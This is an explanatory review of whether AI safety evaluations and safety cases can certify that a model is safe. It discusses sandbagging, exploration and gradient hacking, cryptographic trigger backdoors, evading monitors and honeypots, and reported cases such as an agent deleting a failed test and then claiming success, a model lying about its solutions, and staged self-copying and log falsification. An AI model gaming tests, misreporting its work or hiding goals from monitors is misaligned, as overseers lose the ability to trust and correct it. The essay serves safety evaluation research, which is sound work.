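# Can alignment, propensity and control evaluations certify that an AI system is safe?

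## Capability tests, and what a certificate of safety would have to show

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside researchers run on an AI model to find out whether it could, or would, cause serious harm. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce prose and computer code. Companies increasingly use them as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Evaluators focus on extreme harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and on what terms.

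A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question or because it will not. The first claim requires evidence about ability, and the second requires evidence about character. A pocket calculator is safe in the first sense because it cannot write a computer virus. A good security engineer could write one but almost certainly won't, and a programming exam is not enough to show that. In the first years of large language models, the claim of inability was usually enough, and most of the tests developers built measured ability.

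### How a failed test becomes an argument for safety

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something if it tried. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide such a test into four steps. Evaluators first work out which abilities a given harm would require and how those abilities depend on one another. They then devise tasks that measure each ability, run the model on them, and combine the results to estimate whether the model could cause the harm.

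The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which an AI company plans to use a coding agent in-house. The agent can do jobs that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It runs code in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer system) and can read the company's code and internal chat, but it doesn't have unrestricted internet access. It prepares the data on which the company trains specialised models for customers, such as one that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The agent might poison this data by replacing a few payment addresses with the address of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, which would later cause the customer's model to send payments to that wallet. A capability evaluation for this harm might test whether the agent can create such a wallet offline and alter a dataset so subtly that a reviewer misses the change.

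If the agent fails, the company can offer an *inability argument*, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the premises this argument needs. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, must have listed the strategies by which the model or its users could cause a disaster. It must also have designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The model must fail the tasks even after training aimed at making it succeed, and that training must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The red team must be roughly as good as the users and the model at thinking up strategies. The failed test supplies only one of these premises, and the others need their own evidence.

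Capability test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, prompting or training a model so that a test shows its full ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. At first it exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating the 5% as an upper limit would have understated the model's ability by a factor of about fourteen, even counting only first attempts.

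Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot give an upper bound. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe capability tests as a way to establish upper bounds, though they concede that a test can prove a capability is present but cannot prove it is absent.

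How much this matters depends on how far the model is from being able to do the dangerous task. Balesni and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the design and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can conclude that it cannot process audio, however it is prompted. Clymer and colleagues also count it as strong evidence of inability when a model still fails after fine-tuning (further training on worked examples of the task), though this evidence covers only the strategies that appear in the examples. Evaluators can therefore clear a model that falls far short of a dangerous task with fair confidence, but a model that almost manages the task may soon succeed with better scaffolding.

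A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability on a test. Fine-tuning is again the main remedy. Evaluators train the model on half of the tasks and test it on the other half, on the theory that a model that has just learned to do well will find it hard to fake poor performance on nearly identical problems. But Balesni and colleagues note that the training examples may themselves come from a model that was sandbagging, or may teach a method that suits the model badly. For example, if evaluators train a model to solve physics problems by exact derivation, the test may miss that it is far better at simulating them. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write training examples of an attack that no human has thought of, so the remedy is weakest for models that exceed human skill.

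### Testing a model that is able to do the harm

An inability argument works only if the model fails the tasks. In the hypothetical case, the evaluators instruct the agent to carry out the wallet attack in a simulation of its future job, and it succeeds about half the time. The company can no longer claim that the agent is unable to poison a dataset, and more tests of the same sort cannot restore that claim.

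By April 2026 a leading developer had reached a similar conclusion about a real model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using heavily for its own work and had released to a small set of customers. Anthropic considers six routes to lasting damage, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data and the model's escape from the company's computers. It judges that the model may be able to do every task these routes require if it has enough computing time, is not monitored and can retry after failing. It therefore generally does not rely on limits to the model's abilities, except limits on its reliability and its ability to act covertly.

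That exception is a small inability argument, and it has the same weakness as larger ones. For most of the tests behind it, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model to bring out its full ability. None of the tests reproduced the actual tasks on the six routes, and Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging, though it thought it unlikely. It also found Mythos Preview somewhat better at acting covertly than its predecessors. The rest of the case depends on whether the model would attempt harm and whether the safeguards would stop it, and evaluators need other kinds of test to answer those questions.

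A *propensity evaluation*, also called an alignment evaluation, tests what a model tends to do when it can choose. Evaluators would now give the coding agent an ordinary job on the invoice data without telling it to attack, leave the payment addresses open to tampering, and watch what it does. Often they use a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that looks real and unobserved. Balesni and colleagues suggest a prompt identical to a genuine chance for the agent to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server. A clean result is ambiguous, because the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the staging. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that honeypots can expose misalignment but can never give robust evidence of alignment.

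A *control evaluation* tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model deliberately tried to defeat them. A red team prompts the coding agent and trains it further to make it attack as cleverly as it can. A blue team runs the defences, typically a second AI model that reads the agent's output and people who review whatever that model flags. The result is the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on the agent's skill but not on whether it would attack without the red team's prompting and training.

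Both methods start from a suspicion, so somebody had to think of the wallet before either could be used. An *alignment audit* is an open-ended investigation of one model for hidden goals or harmful tendencies, using any available method. Auditors of the coding agent might question it at length, give it strange assignments, read its written reasoning, or examine its internal computations, looking for anything the company did not intend. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, another AI model, called an "investigator", did much of the questioning. It could also set Mythos Preview to work with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

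### The forms a safety case can take

Results like these mean little until someone fits them into an argument, such as a *safety case*, which uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Clymer and colleagues, who borrow the idea from British industry, expect AI developers to change their arguments as models grow stronger. Developers would first argue that a model is unable to cause harm, then that control measures would prevent it from doing so, and then that it is trustworthy, meaning that it behaves well despite being able to cause harm. Eventually, they would rely on the judgement of other AI systems.

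Balesni and colleagues apply the idea to *scheming*: knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. They write the risk as a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

If any factor is close to zero, so is the risk. Each form of safety case is an attempt to show that one factor is small.

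| Form of safety case | What the company would claim about the coding agent | Factor it lowers | Evaluation that feeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | It cannot plan and carry out a covert scheme | P(can scheme) | Capability evaluations of scheming |
| Harm inability | It could do no serious damage even without safeguards | P(harm \| will scheme) | Capability evaluations of sabotage, hacking and self-replication |
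| Harm control | The safeguards would stop it | P(harm \| will scheme) | Control evaluations |
| Alignment, as support only | It would not try | P(will scheme \| can scheme) | Propensity evaluations, with checks that the good behaviour is not a pretence |

An alignment audit provides evidence about the same factor as the propensity evaluations. Studying the training process can also support a claim of alignment, if researchers learn which features of training tend to produce scheming and can show that these were absent.

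The hypothetical company tries each form of argument in turn. Scheming inability fails because the agent does well on most tests of scheming in its visible reasoning, and nobody will always be watching that reasoning. Harm inability fails because the wallet attack shows that the agent can cause harm. The company then tries control, and the red team beats two sets of safeguards before the company arrives at a third. With the third set, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those that reach them, so about 1.5% of attacks go unnoticed (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005). Half of these fail through the agent's own mistakes, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed. As further support, the company runs a thousand honeypots, in which the agent acts safely 99.9% of the time.

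The numbers are invented, and Balesni and colleagues call many of the assumptions behind them open research problems, but the relative weight given to each argument is deliberate. In 2024 they held that no safety case could rest mainly on alignment, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong argument for alignment or whether one was possible. (Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview relies more on evidence of alignment, treating it as one of two pillars.) Control arguments still depend on capability testing. Balesni and colleagues class them as a kind of inability argument, which claims that the agent cannot do the harm *with these safeguards around it*. If the red team failed to draw out the agent's best attack, a low success rate proves as little as GPT-4 Turbo's 5%.

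### What it would take to certify

A developer might find a safety case persuasive enough to act on, but a certificate has to convince people who did not build the system and cannot take the developer's word for it. For a regulator's purposes, *certifying* a system means supporting a stated safety claim, for a stated use, with a known chance of error that an outsider can check.

The claim must be precise enough to turn out false, and "the agent is safe" is too vague for that. The hypothetical company first claims that the agent poses no unacceptable risk within its one-year lifetime. For one threat, it then narrows this to the claim that the deployment is unlikely to lead to poisoned data in that year. A control evaluation can provide evidence for or against this narrower claim, and a regulator could tell afterwards whether the company had been wrong.

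The use matters because evidence that supports one use of a system may not support another. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give an example from AI systems that make judgements about people. Good results may justify using a system to detect a certain eye disease from photographs of the retina, but using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence. They propose a "Validity Case" that ties each claim to its evidence, its permitted uses and an independent review. By the same reasoning, a certificate for the coding agent would lapse if the company gave the agent open internet access. The use also includes a period of time. Clymer and colleagues attach every safety case to a fixed period, after which regulators would have to reassess it. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment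 Plausibility*, a proposal for regulating AI in healthcare, regard evidence from a single point in time as insufficient for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next.

A known chance of error is harder to establish. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of an acceptable threshold. The hypothetical control result of 0.75% is higher, but it is the chance that the agent succeeds *if it attacks*. If poisoned data counted as the catastrophe, the company could meet the threshold only by showing that the chance of an attack was below about 13%. That figure would have to come from the evidence on alignment, and a thousand honeypots can't provide it unless someone knows how often a scheming agent would have taken the bait. That frequency is the *detection rate*, the chance that an assessment finds a fault that is there. Without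 it, a clean record is encouraging, but we can't say how strong the evidence is.

Outsiders must be able to check all this, because the developer has a stake in the result. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. They also recommend that auditors keep investigating after approval and revoke the certificate if the evidence for it no longer holds.

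Capability tests never gave regulators a standard for certifying safety, and critics said so early. *Taking control* (2023) bluntly objects that company policies built on dangerous-capability evaluations "reverse the burden of proof", because they let development continue until a danger appears. It proposes prohibiting development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) asks for evidence that risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours explicit thresholds and makes the developer responsible for showing that its model meets them.

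The complaint is fair, although it understates how useful a capability test can be to a regulator. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, that is solid evidence that it has the capability, and a rule can require security measures or a halt in response. But the regulator has no way to tell when such a model is safe enough to use. Lawmakers have had the same difficulty. A 2024 California bill, which Clymer and colleagues cite as too vague to apply, would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities", which doesn't help with a model that has them. The European Union's AI Act requires model evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes, it gives little guidance on what the evaluation should include.

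In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate and that the test tasks resemble the real danger. Development would stop if the justification was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart thought that many of these assumptions could not be justified well at the time.

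## What theory says a passed test can prove

A regulator who requires developers to declare their assumptions needs to know which ones to look for. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sorted evaluations into four classes by what evaluators must assume about the model to trust the result.

| Class of evaluation | What evaluators do | What they must assume | What it can measure |
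|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, without training on the task | Give the model tasks and read its answers | The model does not game the test | Ability or propensity |
| Behavioural, after reinforcement learning on the task | Reward the model for success, then test it | No exploration hacking | Mainly ability |
| Behavioural, after fine-tuning on worked examples | Train the model on a random part of the examples and test it on the rest | No gradient hacking | Mainly ability |
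| Understanding-based | Study how the model works inside | Hubinger leaves this open | Propensity, if the method works |

### How a model could defeat each class

Most evaluations do not train the model on the task, so it isn't penalised for a wrong answer. A model that recognises the test can therefore give whatever answer suits its purposes. A second test of the same sort could be gamed in the same way, so evaluators need some other reason to believe that the model isn't gaming them. Hubinger thinks they would probably have to believe that the model has no situational awareness, meaning no grasp of its own circumstances. That was already hard to believe by 2025, when Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues cited commercial models that had correctly recognised a test in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

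In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Evaluators only have to recognise success, so they can use this method on tasks they couldn't demonstrate. Hubinger's example is a model that learns to rent cloud servers and train other models on them. If the model deliberately does badly, training should push it to do better. The model can prevent this by *exploration hacking*, which means never making a successful attempt. There is then nothing for training to reward, and the model appears unable to do the task.

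Hubinger's remedy is to mix in examples of humans doing the task, so that the model sometimes produces a success that training can reward. This works as long as the model cannot tell which tasks humans can demonstrate. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have since fine-tuned models to hold back in this way. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks but maintained their performance on related tasks. Jang and colleagues also found that leading models could reason explicitly about limiting what they tried if they knew enough about their training.

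Fine-tuning on worked examples removes the problem of exploration, because the model learns from examples the evaluators wrote rather than from its own attempts. The model could still resist training through *gradient hacking*. The training procedure, gradient descent, adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its errors. If the model committed to failing badly at the task whenever it noticed that its goal had changed, any step that altered the goal would increase its errors, so gradient descent would leave the goal alone. Hubinger thinks this would require very detailed knowledge of how training affects the model's own thinking. He expects evaluators can trust this class of test until models are well beyond human ability, unless a developer gives the model a database for recording its commitments or lets it edit its own weights.

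Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), is more concerned about more mundane failures. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and put five in the training set and five in the test set. If colluding with other AI systems is in the test set, a model that sandbags only on collusion will never be trained against doing so. A random split protects against this only when there are many examples. A model may also recognise its own writing, so it could imitate the human examples faithfully during training and still underperform in the test, where it has to produce the whole answer.

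### Why training does not rescue propensity tests

Training on the task helps a capability evaluation, which measures what the model could do if it tried, because training is a way to make it try. Suppose evaluators reward the hypothetical coding agent for slipping its wallet address into the invoice data. If it still fails after thorough training, they have learned something about its ability. If it succeeds, they know it can do this, but not whether it would have done so in its ordinary work. A propensity evaluation measures that default behavior, which training changes. Training the agent to leave the addresses alone would be no better, since a clean result might only reflect that training.

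To get around this, Hubinger considers treating the search for hidden goals as a skill and rewarding the model for using it on itself. Evaluators could supply examples of deception they had found in other models, but none from this model, because they haven't caught it. If the model found its own hidden goal, it could infer that humans did not know how to demonstrate this kind of deception. It could then choose not to report that one finding, and training would never have an honest report of it to reward. The evaluators would conclude that the model had searched itself and found nothing.

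For the remaining tests, which are based on understanding the model, Hubinger puts three question marks in place of the assumption. He hoped that researchers might follow a model's internal workings throughout training to make sure it never became deceptive, but he knew of no reliable way to measure how well they understood a model. In 2023 he also argued that good alignment tests weren't urgent, because the models of the time mostly could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That argument is weaker now, since Anthropic no longer relies on general limits to the model's abilities in its report on Mythos Preview.

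The missing assumption could be that evaluators know how accurate their instrument is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a probe that detects from a model's internal state whether a dangerous mode is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the mode is active and when it isn't, the paper's formula implies that about 1.5 million samples of real use and as many test samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The rarity of the dangerous mode no longer matters, but evaluators also need access to data from real use.

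### A signal that no tester can fake

Evaluators might try to make their tests so realistic that the model can't tell them from real use. Hubinger argues that a sufficiently cautious model would still have the advantage, because it can treat every situation as a test until it sees evidence that no tester could have produced.

His example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. When Hubinger wrote, nobody had found the primes, and finding them was far beyond existing computers. But anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. A model could behave well until somebody showed it the primes, then act on its hidden goal. Even testers who knew every detail of this plan could not produce the primes, so they could not trigger the behavior or write a training example to remove it.

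Srivastava proves a formal result related to this argument. The proof uses a trapdoor function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but only the holder of a secret key can run backwards. The model misbehaves whenever its input contains a puzzle with the correct solution attached. In real use, the key-holder supplies such inputs. A tester who sees only the model's answers, and has a realistic amount of computing time, can do almost no better than guess whether the answers come from this model or a safe one.

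The proof also requires that the tester cannot run the function forwards. Otherwise, the tester could pick a solution, compute the matching puzzle and trigger the misbehaviour. The factoring example is more robust here because its puzzle is one fixed number, so knowing how to multiply doesn't help the tester find its factors.

Both arguments show that such a model could exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. A model that acts only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must also wait until someone finds them. It does no harm in the meantime, which might be acceptable for a certificate that lasts a year. The danger is greater if a model acts on evidence that is hard to fake but common in real use, such as weeks of consistent news from many independent sources.

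### How far a pass should change one's mind

Even a test that some models can beat may be worth something, and the detection rate determines how much. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has a hidden goal, and let *d* be the detection rate. Assume that there are no false alarms, so a model without a hidden goal always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

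P(hidden goal | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 5%, so that 50 of every thousand models have a hidden goal. If the detection rate is 90%, five of the 50 pass, along with the 950 models without one. A model that has passed therefore has a 5 in 955 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 0.5%. If the detection rate is only 20%, 40 of the 50 pass and the chance is 40 in 990, or about 4%, which is barely lower than the 5% before the test. Reducing the chance to 0.1%, the example threshold that Clymer and colleagues give for catastrophe, would require a detection rate of about 98%, so that the assessment missed only about one of the 50.

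| Probability before the test | After a pass, detection rate 20% | After a pass, detection rate 90% | After a pass, detection rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 2% |

The starting probability matters as much as the test does. If two regulators initially put the chance that a system is scheming at 1% and 50%, and it passes a test that detects 90% of schemers, their estimates fall to about 0.1% and 9%, even if they agree on every detail of the test. Nobody has a record of past schemers that could settle the starting figure, so this disagreement may last.

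With safeguards in place, the company in the hypothetical case only had to show that the chance of an attack was below about 13%. Assuming any agent with a hidden goal would attack, even the regulator who starts at 50% could accept a detection rate of about 85%.

Repeating a weak test could in principle make it a strong one if its misses were independent. Eighteen tests that each detect 20% of hidden goals would then together catch about 98%. But a model that recognizes one staged opportunity as a test will probably recognize others like it, and the combined rate may then stay close to 20%.

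Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This can happen only if the test has false alarms, meaning that sound models sometimes fail it. Without false alarms, a pass can only lower the probability of a hidden goal or leave it unchanged. For example, say the probability of a hidden goal is 5% before a honeypot test. If a sound model fails the test 5% of the time and a careful schemer never does, a pass raises that probability to about 5.2%.

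### What ten thousand clean trials show

Developers can also count failures directly. If a model fails with a fixed probability *f* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 10,000 trials, this chance drops to 5% when *f* is about 0.03%, so 0.03% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean trials. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a model would still fail about 300 times in a million uses.

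Srivastava does the same calculation in reverse. If an input that triggers a failure comes up once in a thousand trials, evaluators need 2,996 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Supporting a comparable figure by sampling alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, which is unmanageable. Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, since nobody has the failure statistics that would make such a target meaningful for AI.

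The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Suppose a trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs but in half of all real ones, and that the model does harm whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise. Evaluators who run 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of estimating the harm rate in real use from the test results will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average, either for this model or for a safe one that behaves identically when the trigger is absent.

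The car in this example does not miss anything on purpose. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the bound no longer holds, because 10,000 clean trials show only how the model behaves in trials. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues formally that when behaviour can depend on signs of a test, a pass shows only that the model belongs to the set of models that would have behaved the same way in that test. That set may include both sound models and models that misbehave everywhere else.

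Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. After simple fine-tuning, the model complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when a prompt only implied one. The result doesn't depend on intent to deceive, because a model that has overfitted to the look of a test produces the same record as a scheming one. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests informative because they can expose violations, and calls a pass necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment.

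### When the model chooses its moment

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a strategic model would do. In their example, a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. It runs the assistant through 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if no test catches it writing insecure code.

A naive safety case would assume that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random, say 1% of the time. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company could be almost certain that an assistant that passed was aligned. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and cares only about what happens in real use, it will behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests and then do as it likes. The odds that the assistant is misaligned are then still 50:50 after the tests, and another million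 tests wouldn't change them.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, it has to choose one rate of misbehaviour for both. If good behaviour in use gains it nothing, its best choice is to misbehave about once in a thousand tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws over 10,000 uses. By Bayes' rule, a pass leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which is too high for any regulator to accept. The tests still greatly limit the damage, because without them the assistant could have inserted a flaw in every use.

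Most real cases lie between these extremes, with occasional clues about whether the model is in a test or real use. If real use is likely to contain an unmistakable sign, the absence of that sign suggests a test, and the assistant's best plan may be to behave well until the sign appears, as in the factoring example. More tests would not catch it. If tests sometimes contain clues that they are tests, but real use rarely contains clues that it is real, a situation with no clues is the best opportunity to misbehave that the assistant can expect. It will misbehave there, and a realistic test can catch it. Whether real use contains signs that tests cannot copy may therefore matter more than the number of tests.

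All of this also assumes that evaluators can recognize harm. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, in which the assistant pursues its own ends with no risk of detection, for example by causing harm that looks like an honest mistake. A misaligned assistant would always prefer this to real compliance. They caution that their models are deliberately simple, and that a result about a model can mislead anyone who forgets what the model leaves out.

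### Are the limits fundamental?

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations have fundamental limits which more thorough testing cannot remove under the current paradigm, in which evaluators judge a system's abilities from its observed behaviour. They hold that these evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability, and that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring propensities. A misaligned system may also use its abilities better than evaluators can elicit them, or find routes to harm that nobody has listed. Warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, and a test after training may come too late, since a misaligned model could already do damage during training or the developer's internal use.

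They are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people, and the limits they call fundamental apply most strongly to systems that act on their own. To test for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training.

Barnett and Thiergart's objection holds up well as a claim about proof. The results of Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava support it, and Srivastava's cover testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. But a certificate requires only a known chance of error, not proof. The Bayesian calculation shows that a pass can be strong evidence when the detection rate is high, and that even a rate of 20% shifts the probability a little. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether anyone can know the detection rate for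 a real schemer. Researchers have measured such rates on models with deliberately planted faults, but they would have to show that the rates also apply to faults that arise on their own.

Another reply is that gaming a test takes ability. Redwood Research describes a dilemma for a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. If it sandbags on only a few tasks, its results may look inconsistent with its other scores or with the trend across earlier models. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to correct the underperformance. The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows what score to expect, for instance on a test of whether a model can manipulate its internal state to fool a probe.

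In early 2025, Redwood Research thought that models were barely on the edge of such deceptive reasoning. The results of Jang and colleagues suggest that models have moved closer to it since then. Developers now try to measure how well their models can hide what they do, but those measurements can run into a regress, because a model that can sandbag might also sandbag the test for that ability.

Selection can also produce test-specific behaviour without any reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to breed out fast copying in digital organisms by checking their copying speed during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in all the other episodes. So a model's lack of strategic ability is reassuring about scheming, but it doesn't establish that the model will behave the same way in use as it does in tests.

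The remaining reply is that outsiders can check the assumptions that developers declare, as Barnett and Thiergart themselves proposed in *Declare and Justify*. Developers would have to show that their elicitation was adequate, that their test tasks were realistic, and that they had considered every route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for human misuse. For a system acting on its own, they saw no clear way to justify the assumptions about elicitation and test tasks, and expected the one about routes to harm to be much harder to justify.

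*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an example of a declared assumption. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The paper's central claim is that this training can cap the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training, a behaviour called exploration hacking. Because the paper states this assumption, readers can ask what evidence there is against exploration hacking.

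Outsiders can review a list of threats or repeat an elicitation with a fresh team. It is harder for them to check that the model did not game the test, because that requires evidence other than more behavioural tests of the same kind. Independent checking also seems rare in alignment research. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share could be as high as 28%. Navaie proposes a code of research practice to make safety claims auditable, but explicitly does not offer it as a way to certify that any system is safe.

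## Tests of what models tend to do

A propensity evaluation needs a scenario in which the model could misbehave, an incentive to do so, and a way of scoring its behavior. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong result when the model isn't scheming, so the design matters even to people who think scheming is unlikely.

### How evaluators build a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has built such scenarios and used them in its work with OpenAI. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) summarise five of them in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

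| Scenario | The model's task | The temptation | Does the prompt press a goal on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Answer a set of questions | Do badly on purpose, because a high score will have an unwelcome result, such as developers removing the model's abilities | No |
| Impossible coding task | Fix a software problem that has no solution | Claim to have fixed it | No |
| Survey falsification | Fill in a private survey about possible upgrades, then copy the answers to a safety board | Change the answers, because the board will refuse upgrades to a model that seems to want power | No |
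| Log falsification | Record measurements, some of them above a required limit | Falsify the log to avoid penalties | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal | Deceive the other player for a higher score | Yes |

An experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs of the log scenario and 1.7% of runs of the sandbagging scenario. The prompt in the first strongly urges the model to pursue a goal, while the prompt in the second assigns no goal, though the scenarios also differ in other ways. Evaluators therefore need to name the scenario when they report a model's rate of misbehaviour, and anyone quoting either figure in a certificate would have to show that the model's stated use resembles the scenario that produced it.

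Evaluators can check whether an incentive affects a model's behavior by reversing it. In the sandbagging scenario, the model normally learns that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version in which a score *below* the threshold would block it. A model that does badly only in the first version is probably responding to the incentive, but if it does badly in both, the questions may be too hard for it.

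For long runs, evaluators often use a second language model to decide what counts as misbehaviour by reading the record and applying a written rubric. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such judge, which Transluce, an AI research organisation, built for records of real coding sessions. It marks whether a behaviour occurred, whether that judgement was borderline, and whether the case was severe, meaning either flagrant or serious in its consequences. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. Transluce's staff rewrote parts of the rubric by hand and took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases.

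Human readers can misjudge a record too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran a set of honeypots on Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The judge marked a few runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought the judge was wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming that they used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

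### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Another kind of test, which takes much less work, asks the model what it would do instead of staging the situation. In one widely cited example, the model is told that it is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions. A model can pick the right answer without having a good character.

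Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are meant to measure. Psychologists who use a questionnaire to measure extraversion have to show that people with high scores behave like extraverts. A safety questionnaire for an AI agent needs the same kind of evidence. It relies on the assumptions that a model's answers match its behaviour once it is running inside a scaffold with tools and memory, and that its behaviour in a few situations carries over to all the others that matter.

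Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption and illustrate it with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it works inside an AI company, that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must then answer whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of mostly irrelevant office messages and files, such as colleagues' lunch plans, a notice that someone has opened the fire-safety policy, an email announcing tomorrow's upgrade to a new model, and a folder of instructions for updating models. Nothing in the stream would mention copying. The agent would have to work out that it was about to be replaced, think of copying itself, and carry out the plan in many small steps, each of which might look harmless.

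The questionnaire therefore differs from the agent's real situation in what the model reads and what it can do. It also leaves out the feedback that lets an agent adjust its plans as it works, and the prompts and stored notes that a scaffold uses to guide the model's reasoning. Any of these differences could change the model's behaviour. Even small changes of wording often change a model's answers, and if a model answers differently when the same situation is described in two ways, at least one answer must wrongly predict what it would do.

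Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite some direct evidence. In some experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when they ran as agents. In another, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Both researchers call this evidence preliminary and regard the first assumption as an open empirical question. Researchers could settle it for a given kind of agent by giving the same model the questionnaire and running it as an agent, then measuring how well its answers predict its actions. Without that comparison, a regulator can learn very little about an agent from a good questionnaire score.

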